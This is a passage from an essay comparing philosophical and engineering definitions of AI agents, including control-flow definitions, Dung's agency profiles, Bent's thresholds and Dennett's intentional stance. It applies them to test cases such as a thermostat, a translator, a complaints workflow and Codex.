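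Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, use a single test for an agent: whether the system repeats a loop of planning, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. They write that this loop "distinguishes an agent from an LLM workflow or prompt", and that for their purposes a system without it is not an agent.

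That is clear, and it gives the right answer for Codex and the translator. But Reid and colleagues also say that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have agentic loops. If rule-based automation qualifies, the thermostat seems to as well. It would then be more of an agent than the complaints workflow, which reads a customer's message and checks its own draft against the refund rules. One solution is to require the planning step. Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when its outputs would count as planning if a human produced them, and switching on the heating at 19 °C probably wouldn't count. But this requirement would likely also exclude much of the rule-based automation they include.

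*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary use of a language model by automatic iteration. In ordinary use, a person writes the prompt, reads the answer and decides what to do next. The paper describes an agent as a program that constructs prompts, calls the model, interprets the answers and triggers further actions without direct human intervention. This excludes the translator and the chatbot. However, the complaints workflow also constructs its own prompts, calls the model three times and sends an email without human intervention. To exclude it, the definition would need to specify what determines the order of the steps.

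### Whether the definition was ever meant as a test

One reply to these objections is that the three parts are just a way to sort research. Guo and colleagues' comparison of earlier surveys has a column listing each survey's "organizing lens", and the entry for Xi and colleagues is the brain, perception and action framework. On this view, the parts help a reader find research on image input or memory, and nobody should expect them to identify agents.

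This is largely right as a defence of Xi and colleagues. They present the parts as a framework that designers can tailor, and they define an agent separately, so the counterexamples don't show that their survey is mistaken.

This reply is less useful for deciding what an agent is. Anyone who uses the scheme must already have decided which systems belong in it, and Xi and colleagues decide this with the textbook definition, which all six test cases satisfy. The reply also doesn't work for people who say that an agent consists of these parts, as Yan and colleagues did in their survey of multi-agent communication. Anyone who relies on such a statement to classify a product needs to use one of the stricter readings and say which one.

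### Loops behind a single chat message

Of the conditions discussed so far, feedback from the environment does best on the hard cases. Applying it to a real product is another matter, because chat products now often run loops of their own. Documentation from Google Cloud, which offers Anthropic's Claude models to developers, works through one message, "What is the weather in San Francisco?":

1. The model's first output says that it needs to search the web and contains a search query.
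2. The server stops the model, runs the search and appends the results to the original request.
3. The server calls the model again with this longer text, and the model answers that it is 65 °F and partly cloudy.

The model has run twice, with a response from the outside world in between. According to the documentation, "there is just one" message from the user's perspective. With a harder question, the cycle repeats until the model requests no more searches or reaches a limit the developer can set, which is five in this example.

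Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement as a "server-side loop". A single request may lead to several searches or runs of code, and after each result the model determines whether to search again. If the loop reaches its limit, the server returns the unfinished work marked as paused. The developer's own program only sends the request and usually receives a finished answer.

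ChatGPT works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, for the much more specific "CHS-114 conference 2025". The results of the first search affect the second, as the feedback reading requires.

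These loops are partly visible. Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* explains that users of the Claude chat product see an indicator during a search and that the reply cites its sources. But it adds that the newest version has no switch for web search, and that Claude searches when it helps. The user doesn't choose between a plain call and a loop, and may not know in advance which one a message will start.

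The chatbot in the test cases had no tools, but many chat products in 2026 do, so they fall between it and Codex. Suppose someone asks one of them to translate a German letter and then, in the same window, asks about CCR8 drugs. The first message may need only a single call, while the second may start an agent loop of several rounds. On the feedback reading, the product acts as an agent for the second message and not, or barely, for the first. Koch and Wellbrock's exclusion of simple chat interfaces can't separate the two messages, because the interface is the same for both. Under the bank's requirement that an agent make changes to other systems, both count as conversation.

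Even that requirement becomes hard to apply when a user asks ChatGPT for help booking a restaurant. According to OpenAI's page, ChatGPT can search for restaurants with available tables and, with permission, enter the user's name and email address on a booking form. The user selects the restaurant and confirms the reservation, so a person takes the step that changes the restaurant's records.

A developer can often settle such cases by checking the record of the run, since Anthropic's servers return a list of the searches they made along with the answer. Someone who sees only the chat window has less evidence, and citations are not a reliable sign. Weber describes a common design in which ordinary code retrieves passages from a collection of documents and puts them into the prompt before the model runs, so the model plays no part in choosing them. In another design, the model decides what to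 search for and may search again after reading the results. Both can produce a fluent answer with citations, but only the second has a loop in which the model's output affects what it reads next.

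## Agency as control over the next step, and as a matter of degree

Many engineers now define an agent by whether the designer's code or the model's output determines its next step. The two designs for searching documents differ in this way.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide for developers, calls both workflows and agents "agentic" but distinguishes between them. In a workflow, the designer's code fixes the path through the tools and the calls to a large language model (LLM). Agents are "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain makes tools for building software on language models. Its *What is an agent?*, from the same year, defines an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which the application's instructions run.

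The programmer Simon Willison had long avoided the word "agent", and once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He explains that the goal gives the loop a stopping condition. He considered specifying that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some products one model sets a goal for another. He also saw no need to require memory, since the loop already adds each tool call and its result to the conversation.

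None of these definitions mentions perception or a brain, so under them the translator does not become an agent just because it is given a photograph of a letter.

### One complaint, two programs

A customer of the online shop writes that one of her six glasses arrived broken, and that somebody promised her a refund two weeks ago. The fixed workflow handles her message like this:

```
topic = model("What is this message about?", message)
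draft = model("Write a reply.", topic, message)
reply = model("Correct this to fit the refund rules.", draft, rules)
send_email(customer, reply)
```

Every message triggers three model calls and one email. The model's output fills in the variables, but the third line runs after the second no matter what the second produced. No line looks up the earlier promise, so this customer will probably receive an explanation of how to claim a refund.

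An agent loop for the same job looks like this:

```
history = [instructions, tools, message]
repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(history)
    if output has no tool call: stop
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    history = history + [output, result]
```

Suppose the tools can look up an order, read the refund rules, issue a refund and send an email. The model might first request the order. If the order record shows that a colleague approved the refund but the payment failed, the model might request the payment again and then write to the customer. If the record shows no approval, it might request the refund rules instead. These six lines of code don't mention complaints or set the sequence of steps, which appears only in the record of a run. With other tools, the same code could fix invoices.

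For a shop that gets the same four complaints all day, the workflow with an order lookup added would be the better program. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks whose number of steps is hard to predict. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. The designer of the loop also keeps some control by choosing its tools and limiting it to 20 rounds.

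The definitions differ on how much control the model needs. Suppose the designer of the workflow adds an `if` statement that sends refund complaints to one drafting prompt and everything else to another. The model's output now determines which instruction runs next. LangChain acknowledges that such a router fits its definition but isn't what most people mean by an agent. Anthropic's definition is nearly the same, but it classes routing as a workflow rather than an agent.

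### A loop with one decision

A loop alone doesn't settle the matter either. In this version of the complaints program, the model's output controls only one thing about the order of events, which is whether to go round again:

```
draft = model("Write a reply.", message)
while model("Does this fit the refund rules?", draft, rules) == "no":
    draft = model("Rewrite it.", draft, rules)
send_email(customer, draft)
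```

Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, documentation from a company that hosts open AI models, treats a program's level of agency as the influence a model's output has on it. The blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…* reproduces a scale from Hugging Face. A program gets no stars if the output never affects its course, one if the output routes it, two if the output calls a tool, and three, the top score, if the output determines whether it continues. The rewriting loop therefore counts as a "multi-step agent". Anthropic describes the same arrangement, in which one call writes and another evaluates, but classifies it as a workflow. It isn't an agent by Willison's definition either, because the loop runs no tools.

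Anthropic and Willison seem right about this program, which can only polish a letter. But "the model decides what happens next" doesn't explain why, since the model's output does determine what happens next. Anthropic's own distinction is also less clear than it looks, because in another of its workflows a central model breaks a task into parts that the designer has not fixed in advance and hands them to other models.

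Counting a model's tools doesn't help much in judging how much control it has over the next step. A coding agent may have just one tool, which runs commands on the user's machine, but a command can be any program. Another agent might have twenty tools that each look up a different kind of record.

Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, restates LangChain's definition and asks separately what determines the output of each step, the choice of the next step, and the set of available steps. These questions distinguish the programs better. In the complaints workflow, the model determines only the outputs. In the rewriting loop, it also chooses between two next steps. Codex determines both outputs and next steps, and it can add to the available steps by writing a script and running it. Weber, who calls any prompt-and-response component an agent, makes a similar distinction. Her "multifunctional"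 agent selects among its functions, while a "monofunctional" one does a single delimited job, such as filling in the settings of one tool.

### Several scales instead of one

In response to the router, LangChain stopped asking which systems are agents and instead asked how agentic they are, as Andrew Ng had suggested. On its scale, a system is more agentic the more its model determines how the system can behave. The scale works for comparing programs built around a language model, but it doesn't cover thermostats or chess engines, and it doesn't distinguish a program that sends an email from one that only drafts it.

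Philosophers had also come to treat agency as a matter of degree, through a different argument. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that existing theories of agency were useless for comparing AI systems because they either excluded all of them, by requiring beliefs, desires and intentions, or included all of them, by requiring only goal-governed interaction with an environment. He proposed a scale with further sets of criteria between these two extremes.

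Two papers from 2023 supplied the dimensions that later writers built on. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, named four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
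- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system receives only the topic and does the rest. The person no longer decides which papers matter or acts on the program's output before the document is finished.

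Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harm, and they borrowed from the economic theory of delegation, in which one party hands a task to another without saying exactly how to do it. This explains their surprising conclusion that factory robots, which may run for months unattended, are "autonomous but do not have agency", because what the robots do affects only the product they are making. They say these robots have no agency at all, although they decline to define agency as a yes-or-no property.

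*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. The paper divides agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. For example, a program that plays any board game well has greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, and a car that drives itself under some conditions has more independent execution than an ordinary car.

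The same system can rank differently on the two lists. For Shavit and colleagues, a model that answers questions about both law and programming has greater goal complexity than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. Knowing more subjects does not raise a system's standing on any item in Chan and colleagues' list.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) turned this approach into a philosophical account that describes a system's agency as a profile across five dimensions. Most of the dimensions have a minimal level and a more demanding one.

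A system has minimal goal-directedness if it tends towards certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs them, so that ascribing a goal to it helps us predict its behavior. Bacteria and chess engines qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it continuously seeks or maintains. High goal-directedness requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose on that basis. A system that doesn't do this may only have learned that an action tends to bring good results.

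A system is minimally autonomous if it can start behaving without someone else's deliberate intervention. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Dung therefore combines two senses of "autonomy" that people often confuse.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else carrying out the action. A system has no efficacy if it only informs a human who then acts. Its efficacy is low if it acts under human supervision or only in a virtual environment, and high if it acts on the physical world without help.

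Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, an idea Dung takes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin. A system ranks higher on this dimension the further ahead it can plan. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness.

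Dung doesn't fully profile a translator or a coding agent, but the criteria are specific enough to apply to both. In this table, the plain prompted model translates the German letter, and Codex fixes the invoices that were a day short.

| Dimension | Plain prompted model | Codex in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most: we can predict its output as an attempt at accurate text, but it keeps no state in place | At least minimal, perhaps high: when a test fails, it changes the code again until the tests pass |
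| Autonomy | None: it runs only when someone sends a prompt | Low: a programmer starts the run, but nobody has to prompt the later calls |
| Efficacy | None: a person has to do something with the translation | Low: it changes files directly, but only on a computer and often under supervision |
| Planning | Minimal: training may have taught it instrumental value, but the job takes one output | Moderate: it searches for and reads files in order to make a later edit |
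| Intentionality | No good evidence: nothing in the run calls for it to revise a reason | Undecided: test results change its course, but that falls short of reflecting on reasons |

The translator's goal-directedness is the rating most open to dispute. Dung writes that we can best predict sufficiently complex language models by ascribing to them the goal of accurate text prediction. But the argument about the pocket calculator seems to apply to the translator too, because a single call produces its answer and stops, without maintaining anything against disturbance. For Dung, the other four dimensions presuppose some goal, so if the translator is like the calculator, it scores zero on all five dimensions and isn't an agent.

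Whether Codex is highly goal-directed is an empirical question. For animals, Dung points to outcome devaluation experiments, in which a researcher trains a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat immediately presses less, without further training, it is responding to the value of the outcome. One could try something similar on Codex by telling it halfway through that the company is about to delete the billing program. If Codex stopped editing, that would be some evidence of high goal-directedness, but weaker than in the rat's case, since Codex might just treat the news as a new instruction.

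*Understanding Artificial Agency* mostly concerns language models as they were in 2023, and some of its remarks don't carry over to Codex. Dung denies efficacy to language models only "when not augmented in some way", and later says, with the same restriction, that they lack both autonomy and efficacy. Those remarks describe the translator. The remark that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it has no such restriction, and it still applies to the start of a Codex run. The remark about text prediction concerns the trained network, whatever tools surround it, but "it is trying to fix the invoices" is more useful for predicting what the whole system will do. Dung also mentions a chatbot whose long-term planning is limited because it can't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next. A tool for saving notes could supply that memory.

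Recent evidence counts against higher ratings for systems like Codex. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, manage files and run commands. The agents did these tasks without help but lacked the self-model needed to recognise reliably when a task exceeded their competence or when to hand it back to their owner. Dung treats tests of this kind of self-knowledge as clues to whether a system can reflect on its reasons.

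A profile also permits some overall comparisons. If a₁ to a₅ are system A's scores and b₁ to b₅ are system B's, then A has more agency than B when

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every dimension i, and aⱼ > bⱼ for at least one j.

Codex scores at least as high as the translator on every dimension and higher on several, so it has more agency. Codex and the thermostat can't be ranked this way. The thermostat is ahead on efficacy, because it starts itself and heats a real room without help, but it is far behind on planning. Dung considers it an advantage that the account doesn't rank every pair of systems. It is still odd that an agent that can delete a company's records scores lower on efficacy than a thermostat just because the records aren't physical.

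### Capacities that work together

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, describes agential profiles with seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. The list overlaps with Dung's, but Chai and Railton put more emphasis on how the capacities connect. Expectation combines representation with goals, because it assigns an expected value to each available behaviour. Decision-making selects behaviour by that value, and learning corrects the expectation by comparing it with what happened.

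The invoice run has roughly this form. Codex represents the billing code, has the goal of correct invoices, and makes an edit that should pass the tests. When a test fails, the mismatch leads to a second correction. A system without expectations could register the failure but would have nothing to correct. This gives a reason for grouping these capacities under one word, which a list of dimensions doesn't. It is harder to confirm that the network computes expected values, because the record of the run would look much the same if the network had just learned what programmers usually do after a failed test.

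Chai and Railton rank simple systems very low in agency but don't exclude them. A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic form of agency, because it responds to a stimulus in a fixed way. A robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room and checks for dust has "some title to being an agent". They describe early versions of ChatGPT as merely reacting to prompts, but an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might look up showings and reviews, consider what the user liked before, and make the purchase. They describe coding agents as among the most commercially mature agents.

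### Where agency begins

None of these scales defines where agency begins. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, required systems to have a combination of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics "to some significant degree", which leaves the cut-off to whoever compiles the list. Regulators who write rules for "AI agents" face the same difficulty, with more at stake.

Dung answers that a profile contains more information than a verdict. Someone who learns that a system is an agent still doesn't know whether it can act without a person or how far ahead it plans. Dung's answer is useful to anyone comparing systems, such as a hospital that wants to know whether a system can act before a doctor approves. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses Dung's profile in medical ethics and observes that the systems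 planned for healthcare so far differ in autonomy. Ou similarly points out that engineers talk about which level of driving automation they are shipping and don't argue over whether a level 2 car is "really" self-driving.

The car industry agreed on its levels, but no two of these lists have the same dimensions. Chan and colleagues include underspecification, Dung includes intentionality, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose 2025 abstract The Living Library reprints, include generality. Each list suits its purpose, but two people using different lists can give the same system different profiles without disagreeing about anything it does.

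Dung's account still draws a line between agents and non-agents. A system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, and every system above that threshold is one to some extent. Even bacteria are above it, so the line is too low to help a regulator. The regulator could instead set a threshold on one dimension, such as efficacy, and give a reason for it, but the rule would then hardly need the word "agent".

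Other writers combine a threshold with degrees. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of systems that companies build for themselves, uses a model by Bommarito and colleagues. In that model, a system needs a goal, perception and action for minimal agency, while iteration, adaptation and a stopping condition are further properties. This minimum resembles the component definition, with a goal in place of the brain. It has a similar weakness, because a system can meet it without iterating. Whether the translator qualifies therefore depends on whether producing text affects the environment.

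Bent proposed a stricter threshold in August 2025, with three requirements:

1. The system must have a measurable impact, which means that it can alter its environment in a meaningful and lasting way.
2. It must pursue goals through planning and execution over several steps, and adapt them to the environment.
3. It must keep and update some representation of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

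Systems that pass are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time, through memory), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent's example of a modest agent is a standard robot vacuum. It rates threshold for environmental interaction and for goal-directed behaviour, since cleaning is its only goal. It rates intermediate for temporal coherence and autonomy, since it stores a map and can return to its charger. Learning is its weakest dimension because it can't improve with experience.

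Bent's proposal treats learning inconsistently. Learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum meets them without it. Yet Bent says that old-fashioned expert systems, which apply a fixed body of rules, fall below the minimum partly because they can't learn.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected ways to measure the five dimensions. One, for tool use, gives an agent 1 point for each best use of a tool, −1 for each misuse and −0.5 each time it ignores a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with seven best uses, one misuse and two missed tools in ten opportunities scores (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5. This score measures how well the agent uses tools. An agent that keeps choosing the wrong tool has just as much control over the next step as one that chooses well. Shavit and colleagues also treat agenticness as distinct from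 how well a system performs a given task.

### Whether Bent's requirements exclude a chatbot with history

Bent clearly means to exclude ordinary chatbots, and gives "basic chatbots" as an example of a simple mapping from input to output. But Bent's reasons for excluding them fit a chatbot without memory better than one that receives the whole conversation with each call.

The state requirement rules out a model that handles each input independently, "without maintaining context or memory". Bent's requirement applies to the system, and a chatbot with conversation history maintains context as a system, even though the harness keeps the record and the model retains nothing. Codex works the same way.

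The goal requirement rules out a language model that responds only to the immediate context, with no longer-term aim in the conversation. Many chatbot conversations are like that. But if a user asks a chatbot to teach her fractions over thirty messages, it may plan a sequence of exercises and go back a step when she gets one wrong, which looks like multi-step planning that adapts to its environment.

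So the exclusion depends on impact, and on whether the user is part of the environment. A chatbot that teaches a student fractions makes a meaningful and lasting change if people count as part of the environment, but changes nothing if only files, devices and other systems do. Bent allows that recommendation systems, such as those that suggest videos, may qualify as agents partly because they affect how users behave, which favours counting people. If influencing someone's choice of video counts, it is hard to see why teaching her fractions should not.

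Bent's three requirements therefore exclude the plain prompted model but not every chatbot with history. To exclude all chatbots with history, Bent would have to require an agent to act on something other than the person in the conversation. That would also exclude the recommendation systems and the negotiator that haggles over the price of a van.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The control column below follows Willison's definition and Anthropic's, since LangChain's wording also lets in routers.

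| System | Control over the next step | Dung's profile | Bent's minimum | Chai and Railton's capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Perhaps a minimal goal; high efficacy, no planning | Not an agent: it doesn't plan | Barely any: a fixed response to a stimulus |
| Plain prompted model | Not an agent | A minimal goal at most | Not an agent | Few: it only reacts to prompts |
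| Chatbot with history | Not an agent | As above, with some planning across turns | Depends on whether users are part of its environment | Few, though it can adjust to replies |
| Fixed workflow | Not an agent | Some efficacy, since it sends email; little planning of its own | Not an agent: it starts afresh with each message | Few: the designer made the plan |
| Codex in an agent loop | Agent | Low autonomy and efficacy, moderate planning | Agent | Most, to a fair degree |
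| Chess engine | Not an agent, as it has no language model | A clear goal and learned planning; efficacy only on the board | Unclear | Strong on decisions; no learning once frozen |

All four accounts agree about Codex and nearly agree about the translator, but they disagree about the chess engine. Bent requires goals that adapt to the environment, not "fixed optimization targets". This seems to exclude a program whose only goal is to win. Yet Bent accepts the robot vacuum as an agent, even though its only goal is to clean.

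The control definitions exclude the engine only because they mention language models, which is easy to fix by counting any trained model. Whether the engine then qualifies depends on what the model must control. Every turn, the engine's program reads the position, computes a move and outputs it, in that order. The output never changes that order, so the engine controls nothing in LangChain's sense. But it chooses every move it makes in the game, and the next position it faces depends on that choice. For Codex, the two kinds of control are the same, because its moves are tool calls and the harness runs whichever one the output requests.

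## Agency as a pattern in behaviour: the intentional stance and formal tests

Someone playing against a chess engine can prepare for its next move by assuming that it is trying to win and working out its best move. Knowing the order in which its program runs would not help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of agency on this kind of prediction, and computer scientists have since turned the idea into calculations and experiments.

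### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a chess computer will do. The physical stance is to work from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. This would take far too long for a whole game, but it is the right way to predict that an unplugged computer won't reply. The design stance is to assume that every part does its job and that the computer follows its program. The intentional stance is to treat the machine as having certain information and goals, and to expect the move that would be most rational given both.

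Dennett regards the choice among these stances as pragmatic. An opponent will take the intentional stance, a programmer redesigning the machine will take the design stance, and a repairman will take the physical stance. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition leaves open whether the machine "really" has beliefs and desires. Dennett points out that an opponent who prefers to call them "Intentional whatnots" will still predict the same moves.

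On this view, a system that we can predict in this way counts as an agent "whatever its innards", in the words of Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). Two chess engines that play the same move in every position must therefore get the same verdict, even if only one has a separate planning module. A list such as brain, perception and action may explain how a system produces its behaviour, but that is a question for the design stance.

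The case for the intentional stance is strongest where the physical and design stances fail in practice. Dennett reports that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the code, and that treating them as rational opponents worked when nothing else did. He makes the same point about a mouse that can see a cat beside one hole and cheese beside another. We know which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or training. Codex is a more extreme case than either. Nobody could follow its network's arithmetic by hand, but it is often a good prediction that Codex will look for the code that counts rental days.

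### Whether everything has a goal

The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), observes that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. This criterion may be too broad. We can describe a boulder as wanting to stay where it is, and that description will always predict its behaviour correctly. We can construct such a goal for any system by defining a score that is 1 whenever the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, which guarantees the system a perfect score.

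Dennett can reply that these descriptions aren't useful, because we can predict just as much without them. But usefulness seems to depend on who is predicting. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a course page, gives Dennett's own version of this objection. He imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by calculating the paths of particles. They don't need to treat stockbrokers as having beliefs, so whether stockbrokers are believers seems to depend on the observer.

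Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a pattern in human behaviour that is there whether or not they need it. In *True Believers* he contrasts two views of belief. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at, while on the other it is more like having style or talent. Dennett accepts part of each view, holding that the pattern is real but can be seen only from the intentional stance.

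In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes the idea of a pattern more definite with the example of an animal that seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. A physiological description is unlikely to show what only these movements have in common, whereas "it is looking for food" covers them all. The thermostat does badly by this standard because a temperature reading and a switch already account for everything it does.

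### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the question "is this description useful?" with a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an "agent" acts to achieve a goal. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs, then

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

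Here M_g is the probability of the outputs if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and M_d is their probability if it is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow. The formula assumes the two explanations start out equally likely.

The averaging gives trivial goals little weight. In an idealised version of the method, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. The goal "do exactly what this system does" takes about as many bits to describe as a full list of the system's behaviour, so it gets a tiny weight and adds almost nothing to M_g.

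In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device rules, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. The agents head for one of the balloons but may make some mistakes. The figures below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so the lower number indicates the better explanation.

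| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Along the walls, turning at each one | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the path is e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the alternative. P(agent) is 1/(1 + e^−6.85), or about 0.999. An agent needn't be efficient. The blue balloon took nearly twice as many steps as necessary but still counts as one, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever get there.

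The wall-following result is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but they think the temptation disappears once we know the rule. However, the experiment allowed agents only four possible goals, all of them balloons, so it never tested "avoid walls" as a goal. A verdict of "device" means that none of those four goals fit the behaviour well. They accept this sort of dependence and call their definition "relative" in the paper's subtitle.

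They also discuss three cases informally. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls in a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, the Go program, is an agent even if it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than its mechanical description, which is a huge list of numbers.

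The same conclusion holds for the frozen chess engine as for AlphaGo's network. Extending the reasoning to a plain prompted model is harder than it looks. The rules of chess define winning completely, so the goal can be stated briefly to anyone, including a computer, but "Translate this letter accurately" is a short description only for an observer who already knows German and English. For an observer who doesn't, a full description of the goal might be nearly as long as a description of the model.

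### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper criticises the method of Orseau and colleagues, which looks only at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour alone won't reveal that its fit is accidental. Under the paper's proposal, the rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

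They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70  
choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

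So the mouse should choose right. Suppose the experimenters then move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The chances of getting the cheese by choosing left and right swap, so a mouse that is after cheese will switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips more than half the time.

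A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues use such experiments in an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The assumption they consider most restrictive concerns how decisions and goals are connected, and it rules out cases such as two agents that share a goal. The answer also depends on which variables the researcher included.

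For Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on at 19 °C and leaves it on as the room gets colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, while the resulting frozen policy generally isn't one. Their definition therefore excludes the chess engine that Dennett's and Orseau's accounts both include.

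### A frozen model that hears news

A language model's weights are also fixed during use, but the model can adapt to new information in its prompt. Kenton and colleagues' two verdicts don't settle this case. The argument here extends their definition beyond what they claim.

Suppose that, halfway through the invoice repair, the programmer tells Codex that a nightly job now overwrites `billing.py` from a template. Edits to `billing.py` no longer last, so Codex will very probably edit the template instead. The network's parameters have not changed, but whether its policy has changed depends on what we call the policy. Write the model's output as f(n, o), where n is the news and o is everything else in the prompt. If the policy is f, it has not changed, and the news is one more input, like a lower reading on the thermostat. If the policy is f(n, ·), the rule that Codex applies to everything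 else once it has the news, then it has changed because Codex's actions now have different effects.

The second reading fits better with how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when informed, and they mention that informing people is easy in ordinary language. Unlike a person's brain, the model's parameters don't change when it receives the news, but the harness keeps the news in the prompt, where it affects every later step of the run. A new run without the news would go back to editing `billing.py`. The thermostat and the chess engine have no input through which anyone could tell them the news.

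MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom worked on *Discovering Agents*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. They borrow a scale from Dennett that ranks ways of adapting, from evolution to experience, planning and finally learning from others. They place language models at the top, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

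Codex may just treat the news as a new instruction, a problem that a devaluation experiment would also have. A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests a control. One could also tell Codex that another program now produces the invoices whatever Codex does. If Codex responds to the nightly job only when its own edits still affect the invoices, that is evidence that the invoices were the reason.

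The other complication is that a plain prompted model may also pass. If a model is told in its prompt that the form for the English translation cuts off everything after 500 characters, it may well shorten its text to fit. It has then adapted to what will happen to its output without an agent loop, since it used no tools and was called only once.

### How much a goal explains

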